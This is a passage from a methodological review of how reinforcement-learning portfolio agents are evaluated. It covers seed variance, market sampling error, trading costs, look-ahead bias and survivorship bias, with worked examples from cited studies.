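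A researcher who trained five of these models and reported only the best would therefore beat buy-and-hold about 82% of the time, even though a single model usually loses to it. A single run is unreliable even with a fixed seed. When Lin and colleagues ran one seed five times on the same machine, returns relative to the benchmark ranged from −83 to +307 percentage points. The graphics processor can add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences that result may grow over 1,200 training episodes.

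Most of this spread looks like luck in picking shares. Lin and colleagues drew 200 random portfolios that trade as much as the agents do, and 23 of them beat buy-and-hold. A randomly chosen model had a higher return before costs than a randomly chosen portfolio 52% of the time (confidence interval 44% to 60%).

Training noise also distorts tuning. Lin and colleagues changed eight settings one at a time, with five runs each, and the best variant beat the original by 13.4 points on the validation years. But five new runs of the unchanged original beat its first five by 8.2 points. With 100 runs of each, the winning variant was clearly better on validation (a median excess return of 13.3% against 6.0%). In the test period it beat buy-and-hold 35 times and the original did so 29 times. That difference is not statistically significant, and reliably separating success rates of 29% and 35% would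 take more than 900 runs of each.

### Seed variance and market variance

Additional training runs give a more precise estimate of an algorithm's average performance in one test period. They add no information about other periods, because every run is tested on the same prices.

*Seed Sensitivity and Risk Efficiency in PPO-Based Portfolio Allocation* (Djomo Goïmba, 2026) reports results for five seeds of one agent trading five US technology-oriented stocks over 412 test days. Sharpe ratios ranged from −0.16 to 1.78 and total returns from −11% to 133%. The sample standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios is 0.77 (the paper reports 0.69 because it divides by five instead of four). By Lo's formula, a 412-day test also has a standard error of 0.78 from market sampling, which running more seeds does not reduce. The table treats the seed and market errors as independent.

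| Training runs | Error of the average ratio from seeds alone | Error from seeds and market together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.79 |

With 100 runs, the seed interval would look very precise, while the real uncertainty about the strategy would be ten times as large.

The same confusion appears in *Portfolio management based on value distribution reinforcement learning algorithm*. The trained policy draws its weights at random, so the researchers ran it 100 times over one 14-month test. The average Sharpe ratio was 2.98 with a variance of 0.015, which they describe as remarkable stability. That variance equals a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with a market error of about 0.93 for 14 months. The 100 runs measure the variation from the random draws, not the market error. Halperin and Itkin more carefully state that their intervals over ten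 seeds measure sensitivity to the seed, not the significance of the Sharpe ratios.

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the average daily correlation between the agents' ranking of shares and the day's returns is 0.0043. This looks significant if the 100 models are treated as independent observations, which gives a p-value of 0.00018. But the models share the same 345 days, and the standard error from chance alone over those days is about 0.0054, which is larger than the correlation. Lin and colleagues reject the test as invalid.

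To report both sampling error and variation across seeds, a researcher can average the results over seeds within each test period or simulated path, then compute an interval across periods or paths, using a block bootstrap if the data are historical. *FR-LUX (2025)*, a study of portfolio learning under trading costs, takes the same approach, treating each combination of market regime and cost level as one observation. But combinations that use the same prices at different cost levels are not independent, so they provide less evidence than separate markets would.

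A second column should show the spread across seeds. An investor who deploys one trained network is exposed to that full spread, so the results should include the worst seeds as well as the average. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of runs. It works well for ranking algorithms, but it is a poor summary of risk because it leaves out the failed runs that an investor would most want to know about. For a robust policy, the relevant comparison is whether its worst seeds also perform better than the non-robust policy's worst seeds.

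### Trading costs and the ranking of policies

A proportional trading cost is a fixed share of the amount traded. If $\kappa$ is the cost rate, $\tau$ the year's purchases plus sales as a multiple of wealth, and $\sigma$ the yearly volatility, the cost lowers the annual Sharpe ratio by about $\kappa\tau/\sigma$. Some papers count only purchases or only sales in $\tau$, so their rate must be twice as high to represent the same cost.

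Hsieh and Gan recalculated the Sharpe ratios of their monthly strategies with three cost rates. The equal-weight portfolio buys once and never trades again.

| Cost rate | Not robust | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 1 | Equal weights, bought and held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.2% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
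| 0.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the robust policy beats equal weights before trading costs but loses to them when trades cost 0.1%. The final wealth figures imply that it trades about 21 times its wealth a year. At 0.1%, this costs 2.1% of wealth a year, which, divided by the volatility of 19%, lowers the Sharpe ratio by 0.11, as in the table. The policy loses its lead at a trading cost of about 0.07%. This break-even cost is worth reporting for any active policy, because readers can compare it with the fees they pay. The policy with a tolerance of 0.01 trades slightly more but still beats equal weights at 0.1%, because it has a larger lead before costs and its higher volatility reduces the effect of costs on its Sharpe ratio.

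Hsieh and Gan subtracted the costs afterwards, so the optimiser did not account for them. A policy with costs in its objective would trade less, but it might still perform poorly. The agents of Lin and colleagues paid costs during training and still traded 18.7% of their wealth a day. This trading cost them 0.028% a day, while their choice of shares earned only 0.015% a day more than the average share. On the agents' training objective, the median random portfolio of 15 shares, bought and held, scored 0.92, while the median trained agent scored −10.98. Trading caused more than half of that gap.

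Exploration noise may be one reason. Lin and colleagues added the random noise that PPO uses in training to networks that had learned to imitate a profitable trading rule, without updating the networks. The shares they held barely changed, but daily trading rose from 21.5% to 49.9% of wealth, probably because the noise kept moving shares in and out of the top 15. An agent trained on such noisy trades learns mostly from their costs.

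Trading costs alone can turn a respectable result into a bad one. In Lin and colleagues' test period, fifteen random shares, redrawn every day, returned 214% before costs and 30% after. In a peer-reviewed comparison, *Factor-based deep reinforcement learning for asset allocation*, equal-weight share portfolios traded about 1% of wealth a day, PPO portfolios about 2% and mean-variance portfolios over 10%. At a rate of 0.1%, fees would take about 0.25%, 0.4 to 0.5%, and 2.5% of wealth a year, respectively. Yet 38 of the 75 papers in Zhang's audit deduct no costs, and only seven model them from data.

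A flat trading cost rate still leaves out the price at which an order fills. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings (2026)* kept the trading agents, price paths and metric fixed and changed only the execution rules. The ranking of the agents often changed with two assets, but was more consistent across execution rules with more assets.

### Look-ahead and survivorship

Look-ahead means that a test uses information an investor would not have had at the time. The most common form is a small timing error, in which a policy reads today's closing price and trades at that same price, although in practice the order would arrive later. Lin and colleagues tested a rule that holds the 15 shares with the highest return over the previous 60 days. It returned 308% when it traded at the closing price and 215% when it traded one day later. Only the first return beat buy-and-hold.

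The choice of assets can also leak future information into a test. Of the 103 Taiwanese shares, 38 joined the researchers' list in 2026, in the middle of the test period. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with the other 65, and the rule still returned 301%, so the late additions did little to distort the result in this case. Language models add a newer source of leakage, because their training data may include information about the test period. Zhang found 51 papers whose test periods were not known to fall after the model's training data ended, and 50 of them had no control for this.

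Survivorship bias arises when the data include only assets that still trade at the end. Every one of the 103 shares had a price on every day from 2016 to 2026, so the sample, like Hsieh and Gan's, contains no failures. To estimate the effect, Lin and colleagues removed 5, 10 or 20 random shares at random dates, each with a final loss of 30%, 60% or 100%. The buy-and-hold return fell from 240% to as little as 175%. The 60-day rule still beat buy-and-hold by 61 to 90 percentage points, compared with 68 in the original data, so survivorship had inflated the returns much more than the gap between the two strategies.

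A comparison of risk is more vulnerable to the omission of failed companies, because their losses belong in the tail of the return distribution. Suppose surviving shares gain 8% a year on average, with a volatility of 30% for one share and 20% for an equal-weight portfolio of 100. Suppose each share also has a 2% chance a year of losing all its value, independently of the others.

| Portfolio | CVaR of the worst 10%, survivors only | CVaR of the worst 10%, with failures |
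|---|---|---|
| One share | 45% | 58% |
| 100 shares, equal weights | 27% | 29% |

Data that leave out failed assets understate risk by 13 points in the concentrated portfolio and by about 2 in the diversified one, so they also understate the benefit of any robust method that spreads wealth more evenly. Correcting this requires a list of the assets that an investor could have bought on each date, together with the final returns of those that stopped trading.
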